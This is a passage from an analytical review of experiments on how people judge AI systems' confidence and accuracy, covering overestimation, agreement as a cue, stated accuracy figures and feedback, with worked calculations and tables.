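Observers thought agents were more confident when they answered quickly. The published slope implies that confidence ratings fell by about ten points for each extra second. Observers also gave higher ratings on easier items, but only when the agent was right. When it was wrong, their ratings were slightly lower on easier items, perhaps because they expected the agent to notice an obvious mistake. People's ratings of their own confidence typically follow the same pattern.

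Speed also affected ratings in the experiments on countries' populations and on emotions. In the second and third experiments, the agents always answered in about a quarter of a second, so speed could not serve as a cue. Speed is a doubtful cue for real AI systems because their response times also depend on hardware and answer length.

The table shows the average confidence that observers attributed to each agent.

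| Experiment | Participants | Task | AI agent | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Finding a faint pattern | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Finding a faint pattern, at machine speed | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Finding a faint pattern, at machine speed | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
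| 6 | 60 | Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

In the first four experiments, observers attributed more confidence to the AI than to a person who behaved the same way. Colombatto and Fleming call this an illusion of confidence in AI. The comparison shows that the difference was unjustified, but it does not show whether observers rated the AI too high or the person too low. In the first experiment, the difference was largest at the start of the trials with each agent and shrank as observers watched more choices.

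For emotions, there was no overall difference in the confidence people attributed to the person and the algorithm, but they attributed more to whichever they watched second. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing human errors made the algorithm seem more confident. A simpler explanation, which fits both orders, is that ratings rose as the session went on.

*The Confidence Trap*, published by the technology site HotHardware, presents this research as an explanation of why people overestimate the accuracy of "smooth-talking" AI. But the agents did not talk, and observers rated how confident the agents were in each choice, not how accurate the choice was. An observer can think an agent is very confident and still be sure it is wrong.

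The fifth experiment tested whether people also take more advice from an AI. Its 52 participants looked for the pattern themselves, then saw another agent's choice and could change their own. When the two disagreed, participants changed their choice 30% of the time, and the odds of a change were about four times as high for advice from an algorithm as for advice from a person. (The article also gives averages of 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person. If these are log-odds, they correspond to 87% and 61%, which is inconsistent with the overall rate of 30%.) Participants did not rate the advisers' confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing the algorithm as more confident caused the difference. They may instead have expected the algorithm to be more accurate.

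Colombatto and Fleming tested the role of such expectations in the last experiment, with 57 people and two algorithms. Observers first saw one algorithm get 54% of its choices right and the other 79%. In the next phase, both were right 65% of the time, and observers no longer learned which choices were correct. They attributed an average confidence of 58.9 to the algorithm that had done better and 55.1 to the other. Beliefs about accuracy can therefore change how confident an AI seems, even when its behaviour is the same. But a 25-point difference in accuracy changed attributed confidence by less than four points, while the gap in attributed confidence between the AI and the person in the same task had been 9 to 12 points. Either people start out expecting a much larger difference in accuracy between AI and humans, or something besides expected accuracy makes an AI seem confident.

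## How accurate people think the AI is, and how accurate it was

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people how many of an AI's five answers had been correct. The average estimate was slightly below three, whether the AI had got one, two or three right. People therefore greatly overestimated the AI that got one right, but their average estimate for the AI that got three right was almost exactly correct. Individual estimates varied widely even for that AI.

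### Asking for an estimate

To measure how accurate people think an AI is, researchers can ask for a percentage, a count or a separate probability for each output. Peters and colleagues asked for a percentage at the end of their attention experiment, and Bhattacharya and colleagues asked for a count. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers and asked how likely each one was to be correct. The average of a person's probabilities is their estimate of the model's accuracy across the whole set.

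People can easily estimate how many questions an AI will get right, but this count is a coarse measure of how accurate they think it is. Suppose one person thinks an AI has a 52% chance of getting each of five questions right, and another thinks it has a 65% chance. Both should guess three, because three is the most likely number correct for any chance between 50% and 67%.

Asking people how likely each of the AI's answers is to be right takes longer than asking for one overall percentage, but it provides more information. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, also called discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is right 55% of the time, someone who gives its right answers an 80% chance of being correct and its wrong answers a 75% chance overestimates its accuracy by about 23 percentage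 points and can barely tell the two apart. An overall percentage would show only the overestimate.

Some questions about accuracy don't produce a figure that researchers can compare with the AI's actual accuracy. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students in Osaka estimated how much of each news article a human had written, with advice from ChatGPT or from other participants. The researchers asked them which source could give more accurate responses. A student who chose ChatGPT might have thought it was excellent or only slightly better than a fellow student.

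ChatGPT and the students were in fact almost equally accurate, at 72.1% and 71.9%. These figures measure how close the estimates were to the truth, not how often they were correct. An estimate 28 points from the truth scores 72%, and someone who always answered "50% human" would have scored about 60%.

Trust ratings alone can't show whether people noticed a change in the AI's accuracy. *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment by Peters and Scharlau in which the accuracy of the AI's labels started at 90% and later fell. Participants' trust had not clearly changed by the time accuracy reached 75%. They may have missed the extra errors, or they may have noticed them and still considered the AI good enough. Asking participants at that point to estimate the AI's accuracy as a percentage would have helped to separate these explanations.

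### Timing and payment

Asking people before the task how accurate they think the AI is measures what they expect of it, while asking afterwards also reflects what they have seen it do. Asking first can change how people use the advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that it significantly affected how often people switched to the least accurate AI's answers. If the question comes afterwards, using the advice may change how people rate the AI, because someone who has just copied most of its answers may give it a high score to justify having done so. When Fu and Hanaki moved their question from after the task to before it in a later experiment, the answers did not differ significantly.

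Payment can encourage people to think harder about an estimate, but the payment rule affects which answer is best to give. Bhattacharya and colleagues paid $1.50 for an exactly correct count in one version of their experiment. This rule rewards people for giving the number they think is most likely, which may differ from the average they expect.

For probabilities, researchers can use a quadratic rule. If a person reports a probability p that an answer is correct, a simple version of the rule pays

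1 − (1 − p)² dollars if the answer is correct, and 1 − p² dollars if it is wrong.

Under one payment rule, someone who is 70% sure earns an average of 79 cents by reporting 70%, compared with 75 cents by reporting 50% and 70 cents by reporting 100%, so people earn the most by reporting their true confidence. Bhattacharya and colleagues used almost the same rule for participants' confidence in their own guesses. In their main experiment, they did not pay for answers to the question about the AI, partly because a 2021 review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha had found no significant advantage for complex payment methods over simply asking.

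### Scoring the estimates

The natural way to score a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy is to subtract the actual accuracy from it, so a positive score means they overestimated. Researchers often report only a group's average score, which can hide large individual errors because positive and negative scores cancel out.

Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time and two groups of ten people estimate its accuracy.

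| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (%) | 25, 30, 40, 45, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 65, 65, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 75, 75 |
| Average estimate | 60% | 70% |
| Average gap | 0 points | +10 points |
| Average size of gap, ignoring direction | 20 points | 10 points |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 22 points | 3 points |

The average estimate in group A is exactly right, but only one member's estimate is right, and the other nine are off by at least ten points. Everyone in group B overestimates the AI, but their estimates are typically closer to its actual accuracy. The groups also need different help. A warning that lowered everyone's estimate by ten points would reduce the average size of the gap in group B from ten points to two. In group A it would stay at 20, because the warning would help the people who overestimate the AI and mislead those who already underestimate it.

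When a study publishes only the average and the spread, readers can still calculate a typical individual error:

typical error² = average gap² + spread²

The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, is about 22 points for group A and 10 for group B.

Researchers also have to decide which measure of actual accuracy to compare people's estimates with. If an experimenter gives each label a 75% chance of being correct, a person who sees 40 labels could easily see 68% or 82% correct. A fair score compares each person's estimate with the accuracy of the labels they saw. The AI's accuracy over thousands of other cases is a better standard for predictions of its future performance.

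### Estimates and actual accuracy side by side

The table compares people's estimates of the AI's accuracy with its actual accuracy in three sets of experiments. The first six rows come from Bhattacharya and colleagues. Their counts have been converted to percentages, and their two groups who answered before seeing the advice have been combined. The last two rows come from Steyvers and colleagues and Peters and colleagues.

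| Task and AI | When asked | Average estimate | Actual accuracy | Average gap (points) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting impostors, low-quality AI | After | 54% | 20% | +34 | 26 |
| Spotting impostors, medium-quality AI | After | 56% | 40% | +16 | 19 |
| Spotting impostors, high-quality AI | After | 58% | 60% | −2 | 23 |
| Spotting impostors, low-quality AI | Before, paid | 66% | 20% | +46 | 21 |
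| Spotting impostors, medium-quality AI | Before, paid | 64% | 40% | +24 | 24 |
| Spotting impostors, high-quality AI | Before, paid | 61% | 60% | +1 | 25 |
| Exam and trivia questions, language models | With each answer | Generally too high | 50% to 63% | Positive | – |
| Sorting abstract figures, imagined AI | After | Not published | 50% | – | – |

People overestimated the accuracy of the AIs that were right 20% or 40% of the time, but their average estimate for the AI that was right 60% of the time was about correct. Individual estimates for the 60%-accurate AI were still typically off by 23 percentage points after the task, almost as much as the 25 points for the 40%-accurate AI. Nearly all of the error for the 60%-accurate AI came from disagreement between participants, so some of them must have underestimated it considerably.

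After the task, the average accuracy estimate was only four points higher for the high-quality AI than for the low-quality one (58% versus 54%), although its actual accuracy was 40 points higher. When estimates hardly vary, people will overestimate a bad AI and underestimate a good one. Even participants who picked a number from zero to five at random would average 50%, overestimating the low-quality AI by 30 points and the medium-quality one by ten, and underestimating the high-quality one by ten. The real answers were less scattered than random ones, but the averages are little evidence that people could tell a good AI from a bad one.

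None of the AIs in the table was right more than 63% of the time, so these experiments can't show whether people underestimate very accurate systems. If estimates stayed near 60% for an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be 30 points too low.

### Guessing who is telling the truth

Bhattacharya and colleagues used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show. In each game, a panel questioned three contestants who all claimed to be the same person, and only the real one had to answer truthfully. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, read 132 transcripts and picked the right contestant in 56% of them, compared with 33% for random guessing.

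The researchers then chose three sets of five transcripts so that GPT-4 had been right about one transcript in the low-quality set, two in the medium-quality set and three in the high-quality set. Each of 545 participants read one set, guessed the real person in each transcript, and then chose between their own guess and the AI's. Half did not know how accurate the AI was.

All three "AIs" were therefore the same model, and the low-quality one did badly only because the researchers had selected mostly transcripts that it got wrong. Participants had no way of knowing this. Those who answered the question before seeing the AI's guesses expected it to be right 64% of the time on average, eight points above its actual accuracy on the 132 transcripts. That was a fairly accurate estimate of how good GPT-4 was at this task, but it was far too high for the five transcripts in the low-quality set.

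The transcripts that GPT-4 got wrong may also have been harder for people. Participants' own first guesses were right 28% of the time for the low-quality set, 41% for the medium-quality set and 37% for the high-quality set. Comparing the AIs therefore also means comparing different transcripts, and with only five in each set, one or two unusual ones could affect the results.

Participants overestimated themselves even more than they overestimated the AI. Those who did not know the AI's accuracy were, on average, 64% confident in their own guesses, but only 36% of those guesses were right. They expected the AI to be right 56% of the time, but it was right about 40% of the time on average across the three sets. Because they expected less of the AI than of themselves, many probably saw little reason to prefer its answers.

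### Expectations before use

People who were asked before seeing the AI's guesses, and were paid for accurate estimates, put its accuracy at 64% on average, compared with 56% for those who were asked at the end without payment. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that timing and payment made no significant difference, but they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which often misses differences when there are only six possible answers. The published averages and spreads imply a difference of about eight percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly three to 12.

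The cause of this difference is unclear because the researchers changed the timing and the payment together and recruited separate participants for the two versions. The estimates differed most for the low-quality AI (66% before and 54% after) and least for the high-quality one (61% and 58%). Some participants may have seen enough implausible guesses to become suspicious, but this pattern could also be due to chance.

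People's expectations of an AI can affect whether they use its advice. Among participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy, the chance of switching to its guess on a given transcript was four percentage points higher for each additional correct answer they credited it with. They gave these estimates after deciding whether to switch, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the AI to fit their decisions. Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues with a lie-detection algorithm that was right 67% of the time. Only a minority chose to consult it, and beliefs about its relative performance influenced that choice.

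What people expect from AI may also change quickly. In their later experiment, Fu and Hanaki added advice from linguistic experts. Participants relied on ChatGPT less in this experiment than in the main one, and reliance on the experts fell between the two. Fu and Hanaki interpret this as a change over time in beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-generated text. An average estimate from 2023 or 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what people expect from AI now.

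### Telling people the true accuracy

The other half of Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants learned how many of the five transcripts the AI had got right, and then chose between its guesses and their own. The table shows the share of all transcripts on which participants switched to the AI's guess, and how often they were right before and after the advice.

| AI's accuracy | Switched: accuracy hidden | Switched: accuracy shown | Correct before and after: accuracy hidden | Correct before and after: accuracy shown |
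|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 30%, then 25% | 25%, then 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 40%, then 38% | 42%, then 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 37%, then 48% | 36%, then 46% |

When people didn't know the AI's accuracy, they used all three versions about equally often. Learning the true accuracy made them switch to the two weaker AIs less often and hardly affected their use of the best one. This fits their estimates, which were too high for the weaker AIs but about right, on average, for the best one.

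Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protected people from the low-quality AI. Accuracy fell by five points to 25% among people who did not know how bad the AI was, and stayed at 25% among those who did. The uninformed group's first guesses, made before anyone knew about the AI, were better, and that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that disclosure improved final answers with this AI. The evidence is slightly better for the medium-quality AI. Informed participants who used it finished six points ahead, which was just statistically significant.

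Some people kept using the low-quality AI even when they knew it had been right only once in five transcripts. This was rarely wise, because an AI that is right 20% of the time on a three-way choice does worse than random guessing. A person who knows nothing else and picks one of the two answers the AI didn't choose has a 40% chance of being right.

Knowing the true accuracy did not help people make full use of the best AI either. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had copied all its guesses, but they were right only 46% of the time. Their average confidence in their own guesses was also about 60%, so they probably didn't think the AI was more accurate than they were. In Loconte and colleagues' lie-detector experiment, people who knew that the AI was right 89% of the time also rated themselves as at least its equal.

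Real users would seldom receive such precise information, because developers can usually report only how a system did on earlier cases. The researchers told participants how the AI had done on the transcripts in front of them. If they had instead disclosed GPT-4's accuracy over all 132 transcripts, they would have told the low-quality group that it was 56%. That group's average estimate was already 54%, so the disclosure would have corrected it very little.

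### The gap for language-model answers

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. All three are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

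GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o mini on 63%. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when shown the explanations that the models wrote by default. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, also summarises the main finding as people generally overestimating language models.

Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's estimates of how likely the model's answers were to be correct with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter, divided by the total probability it assigns to A, B, C and D. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". In one of their illustrations, the model's internal confidence in an answer is 46%, while a person who has read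 its explanation is 95% sure the answer is correct.

The researchers define the calibration gap as the difference in calibration between people and the model, and the discrimination gap as the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps compare people's confidence with the model's internal confidence, so they differ from people's estimate of the model's accuracy minus its actual accuracy. If a model were internally overconfident, people who matched its confidence perfectly would have no calibration gap but would still overestimate its accuracy.

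In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths, which opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps shrank when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This suggests that people overestimated accuracy partly because the explanations did not express the model's uncertainty, and that developers could reduce the overestimation without making the model more accurate.

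The size of the overestimation depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. Their selection covered the range of the models' internal confidence roughly evenly, although low confidence was rare in the full set of exam questions, so the models were probably less accurate than they would have been on a random sample. Someone with a realistic idea of how GPT-3.5 did on such exams could still have overestimated it here, much as people overestimated GPT-4 on the transcripts that Bhattacharya and colleagues had picked because GPT-4 made mistakes in them. However, Steyvers and colleagues' participants judged each answer separately, so they had more chance to notice the weak ones.

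### The unpublished answers from the attention experiment

The article on the attention experiment by Peters and colleagues doesn't report participants' estimates of how often the labels were correct, and neither does Peters's dissertation, which also discusses the experiment. The estimates may be in the article's public data repository on the Open Science Framework.

Participants' answers would be hard to interpret even if they were available, because the AI's true accuracy depends on what they were counting. The label for each pair of figures was right for both, one or neither in equal numbers of trials, so 50% of the figures had a correct label. But a participant who counted only the trials in which the label was right for both figures could reasonably say that the AI was right 33% of the time. Counting every trial in which it was right for at least one figure would give 67%.

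An answer of 50% would also reveal little, because it is the middle of the scale and a natural choice for someone who has no idea. People would also reach 50% from their own judgements, however good they were at the task. If half the labels were correct, someone who sorted 80% of the figures correctly would accept about 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, and so would judge half of all labels correct. Someone who sorted only 60% correctly would also judge half of them correct. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same two people would judge 74% and 58% of its labels correct, so their estimates would show much more about how well they could track its accuracy.

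Participants also knew that no AI had produced the labels. Their estimates would therefore reflect how they remembered a long series of labels, and their expectations of AI would matter less. The experiment could be useful for studying memory, but it is a poor test of whether people overestimate the accuracy of real AI systems.

Each participant's accuracy estimate would be most informative alongside their judgements during the task. If someone had accepted half of the labels, implying that 50% were correct, but later estimated 70%, the extra 20 points must have arisen when they summed up the session.

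## How people arrive at an estimate of the AI's accuracy

People who use AI advice may never find out whether it was right. A college that rejects an applicant on an AI's advice, for example, doesn't learn how that applicant would have done. Users in this position can still notice how often the AI agrees with them, and they may treat frequent agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

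Suppose every question has two possible answers, such as "real" and "fake". The user is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability ha. They also agree when both are wrong, with probability (1 − h)(1 − a), because there is only one wrong answer to give. Therefore:

agreement rate = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

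A user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time agree on 66% of the questions, because both are right on 63% and both are wrong on 3%. If the user takes this rate of agreement for the AI's accuracy, they will think the AI is slightly less accurate than they are.

| AI's accuracy | Agreement with a user who is right 60% of the time | 70% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
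| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 66% | 82% |

The less accurate the user, the closer the agreement rate is to 50%, and a user who guesses at random will agree with any AI half the time. The agreement rate therefore overstates a bad AI's accuracy. For example, an AI that is right only 20% of the time agrees with a 70%-accurate user on 38% of questions.

With three possible answers, two wrong answers match only about half the time, so the second term is halved. This may help explain why participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' impostor-spotting task gave such similar accuracy estimates for AIs that were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. Given how often participants' own first guesses were right, the formula predicts that they would agree with each AI 34% or 35% of the time, so counting agreement would not have helped them tell the AIs apart. Their estimates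 were much higher than that, though, so they can't simply have been counting agreement.

Users who know their own accuracy can work backwards from the agreement rate in a two-way task:

a = (agreement rate − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

Users who agree with the AI 66% of the time and correctly believe that they are right 70% of the time (h = 0.7) would estimate the AI's accuracy at 90%, which is correct. If they wrongly believed that they were right 90% of the time, they would estimate it at 70%. Users who are overconfident about their own answers therefore underestimate a good AI.

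People who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them overestimate its accuracy when they share its errors. If the user and the AI are both right 70% of the time and give the same wrong answers to the remaining questions, they always agree, so the AI looks perfect to the user. Its advice is also useless to this user, because it never differs from what they would have answered without it.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people improve on the shortcut of judging an AI by how often it agrees with them, by counting agreement for more when they are sure of their own answer. Suppose a user is right 95% of the time when sure and 55% of the time when unsure. An AI that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question would agree with the user on 86% of the questions they are sure about and 54% of the others.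 The 86% is close to the AI's actual accuracy.

Pescetelli and Yeung first tested this with 46 people who judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four fictional people with recorded voices. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups valued advisers who were accurate and advisers whose confidence was well calibrated. But when Pescetelli and Yeung made the advisers' errors overlap with the participants' own, trust without feedback differed from trust with feedback in the way expected if people use the shortcut.

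### Three models with the same accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge AI in the same way. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. For each of the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer, which was right for 14 of the cases and wrong for six.

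Each person worked with one of three models, all of which were right on 14 of the 20 cases. One gave the majority's answer every time, including the six times the majority was wrong. Another gave the majority's answer on only eight cases, avoiding all six of its errors but making six others. The third fell in between. Nobody learned which answers were correct.

People who had agreed more with their model thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. They also followed it more on ten further cases, where all three models gave identical advice. Switching to the model's answer differed by about half a standard deviation between the models with the most and least agreement. People followed the model they had agreed with more, whether it was right or wrong. The least trusted model could have corrected all of the majority's mistakes.

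In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the last ten. People then relied more on the 80% model, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a reliable effect. If anything, they followed the 80% model slightly less when it had agreed with them often. Lu and Yin suggest that people who disagree with a model and then learn that it is very accurate may conclude that they are bad at the task.

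The agreement formula shows how they might reach that conclusion. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the person's. If the two agree on half the cases, the formula implies that the person is right 50% of the time. If they agree on 80% of the cases, it implies that the person is always right. Both conclusions would be wrong here, because the majority was right on 70% of these cases and Lu and Yin had arranged the errors deliberately.

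Lu and Yin's third experiment varied how confident people were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model when they were confident reduced people's reliance on it only if they had also been confident in the cases where they agreed. This result is less secure than the others because Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight of 12 cases. They did this because the groups had ended up with different amounts of agreement, but the selection could have undone the random assignment.

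*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same effect on difficult cases. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. On ten hard cases in the first half, the AI agreed with the participant's prediction nine times, five times or once. The amount of agreement had almost no effect on how much participants relied on the AI in the second half. More agreement made them more confident in their predictions, but only if they had not been told the outcomes.

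The two results are compatible. Fogliato and colleagues' participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. An AI that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with them on about 46% of those cases, and an AI that was right half the time would have agreed on 50%. Participants could therefore learn almost nothing about the AI's accuracy from how often it agreed with them, and they were right to ignore agreement. Fogliato and colleagues also told all participants that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, which may have given them less reason to look for other clues.

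### Errors people notice and errors they miss

An error can only lower people's estimate of an AI's accuracy if they notice it. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, asked 225 people to accept or reject labels that said whether each of 30 sentences from product descriptions was about a jacket or a laptop. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one about pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were impossible, such as one that mentioned buying a cheap new one without saying what. The researchers still knew the correct answers because the original writers had been asked to describe one product or the other.

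Three groups saw the same sentences with eight wrong labels, so the AI's true accuracy was 73%. The wrong labels were on easy sentences for one group, difficult ones for another and impossible ones for the third. Two more groups saw only correct labels. Nobody was told the right answers, and at the end participants estimated how many labels had been correct.

| Wrong labels | Labels accepted | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
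|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, on easy sentences | 64% | 66% | 73% |
| Eight, on difficult sentences | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Eight, on impossible sentences | 86% | 78% | 73% |
| None, same 30 sentences | 89% | 82% | 100% |
| None, 30 easy sentences | 99% | 95% | 100% |

The groups differed mainly because people missed the less obvious errors. On the impossible sentences, where eight of ten labels were wrong, participants in the third group accepted 67% of the labels. Some explained that they had accepted a label when either product was plausible. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious errors may weigh more in people's estimates because they come to mind more easily, but the figures for the first group don't support this. Those participants rejected 36% of the labels and estimated that 34% were wrong, so they did not exaggerate the obvious errors.

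In the other four groups, people thought more labels were wrong than they had rejected. The third group, for example, rejected 14% of the labels but estimated that 22% were wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people remembered being unsure about some labels they had accepted. The second group's average estimate was exactly right, but apparently only because the errors people missed were offset by the doubts they remembered.

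People therefore lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy most for obvious errors, which they can easily correct, and least for hidden errors, which they are likely to follow. The exact figures may differ for AI, though, because participants in the experiment did not know whether a person or a machine had labelled the sentences.

### Reading a stated accuracy figure

Developers can state an AI's accuracy so that users don't have to infer it, but users may not act on the figure as stated. In choices between gambles, people tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller, a pattern called probability weighting. If people do the same with accuracy figures, they will treat a very accurate AI as less accurate than it is, and a very inaccurate one as more accurate.

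In Li and Steyvers's experiment on learning to use confidence scores, participants at first reacted too weakly to differences between the scores. That alone would have made them read 90% as 82% and 10% as 18%. But their baseline trust in the AI made them read every score as higher, so they overestimated low scores far more than they underestimated high ones. Each score was for a single answer, and people may treat an overall accuracy figure differently.

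Probability weighting also can't explain by itself why people prefer their own answer to that of a more accurate AI. If someone reads the AI's 90% as 82%, they should also read their own 70% as about 64%, which is still lower. Weighting can reverse the order only if they discount the AI's figure but not their own confidence. Someone who feels 85% sure would then prefer their own answer to that of an AI whose 90% they read as 82%. Overconfidence would produce the same choice even if they read the AI's figure correctly, so to distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need to ask people how they read the figure and how sure they are of their own answer.

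General information about an AI may also leave people with wrong ideas about where it is reliable. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, one group received such information and another did not. Both groups put the AI's overall accuracy at 67% or 68% on average, but the informed group's individual estimates were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the other group. The AI was right 73% of the time when it recommended "Over 21" and 80% of the time when it recommended "Under 21". The informed group estimated 71% and 62%, and the other group 65% and 58%, so both groups wrongly thought the "Over 21" recommendations were more accurate.

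### When performance departs from what people expect

People who are told a model's accuracy form an expectation that later experience may contradict. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust in a model, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated one. Papenmeier and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people trusted a model more if its stated accuracy was high, but that this effect shrank when they saw it do worse.

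People should revise a stated accuracy figure more when their own results are more surprising. Suppose a developer says that an AI is right 95% of the time, and a user checks 20 of its answers. At that accuracy, the AI would make three or more errors about 8% of the time, so three errors are only weak evidence against the claim. It would make six or more in only about one in 3,000 such samples. A user who finds six errors should suspect that the figure doesn't apply to their kind of question, even if the developer measured it correctly on other questions.

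People also have expectations of an AI when nobody has stated its accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Their reliance on it tended to start high. It fell when they saw evidence of errors but did not rise after a run of good advice.

A high starting estimate, rather than unfairness towards mistakes, may explain why people's estimates of an AI's accuracy fall more after wrong answers than they rise after right ones. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that expectation as strongly as if they had already seen four right answers and one wrong one. Four more right answers would raise their estimate to eight in nine, or 89%. Four wrong answers would instead lower it to four in nine, or 44%. The wrong answers change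 the estimate four times as much because they are much more surprising.

Giving feedback to an AI can also change how accurate people think it is. In one experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people gave feedback on a system that looked for human faces. Some believed the system was learning from their feedback, while others thought the feedback would go to the researchers for quality control. Giving feedback could change people's estimates even though the system's accuracy stayed the same. People may therefore misjudge whether a system that seems to be learning has improved.

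### Learning whether the advice was right

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues compared an assistant that always argued for the right answer with one that always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct, the always-right assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

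Participants who received no feedback could not have judged the assistant's accuracy by counting how often it agreed with them. In the first two experiments, Jones and colleagues opened with four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. An assistant that was always right would agree with the two correct answers, and one that was always wrong would agree with the two wrong answers, so both agreed with every participant exactly half the time.

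The only other clue was the quality of the assistant's arguments, in conversations that could last five minutes. Participants made poor use of it, even though some of the wrong positions were hard to defend coherently. The questions were deliberately difficult, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. People who know more about a subject might recognize an always-wrong assistant even without feedback.

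Feedback worked here because it quickly and directly showed whether the AI had been right. With two possible answers, a participant who followed the advice and then learned they were wrong knew that the AI had been wrong too. In a third experiment, past accuracy mattered no more in conversations than when the AI only stated its answer, so participants may simply have learned whether the AI's answer was a useful cue. But five questions are too few for precise estimates. In the first experiment, participants' confidence did not shift reliably more towards an assistant that had been right half the time than towards one that had always been wrong.

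### Physicians who saw 60 patients recover or not

Other feedback shows only what happened after a decision, so the user has to work out whether the AI was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave each physician this kind of feedback on 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

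The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug didn't work, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated how effective the drug was for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

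| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the patients labeled high-sensitivity, so about 65% of those patients would be expected to recover, compared with 48% of the others. The AI's prediction would have appeared correct to a physician who noticed only how many patients in each group recovered. To discover the mistake, physicians had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

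Even a comparison of the two recovery rates is uncertain for one physician. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. If recoveries were random, the two rates would differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time. But these chance differences would favour each label equally often, so they can't explain why the average rating was 18.5 points higher for one label.

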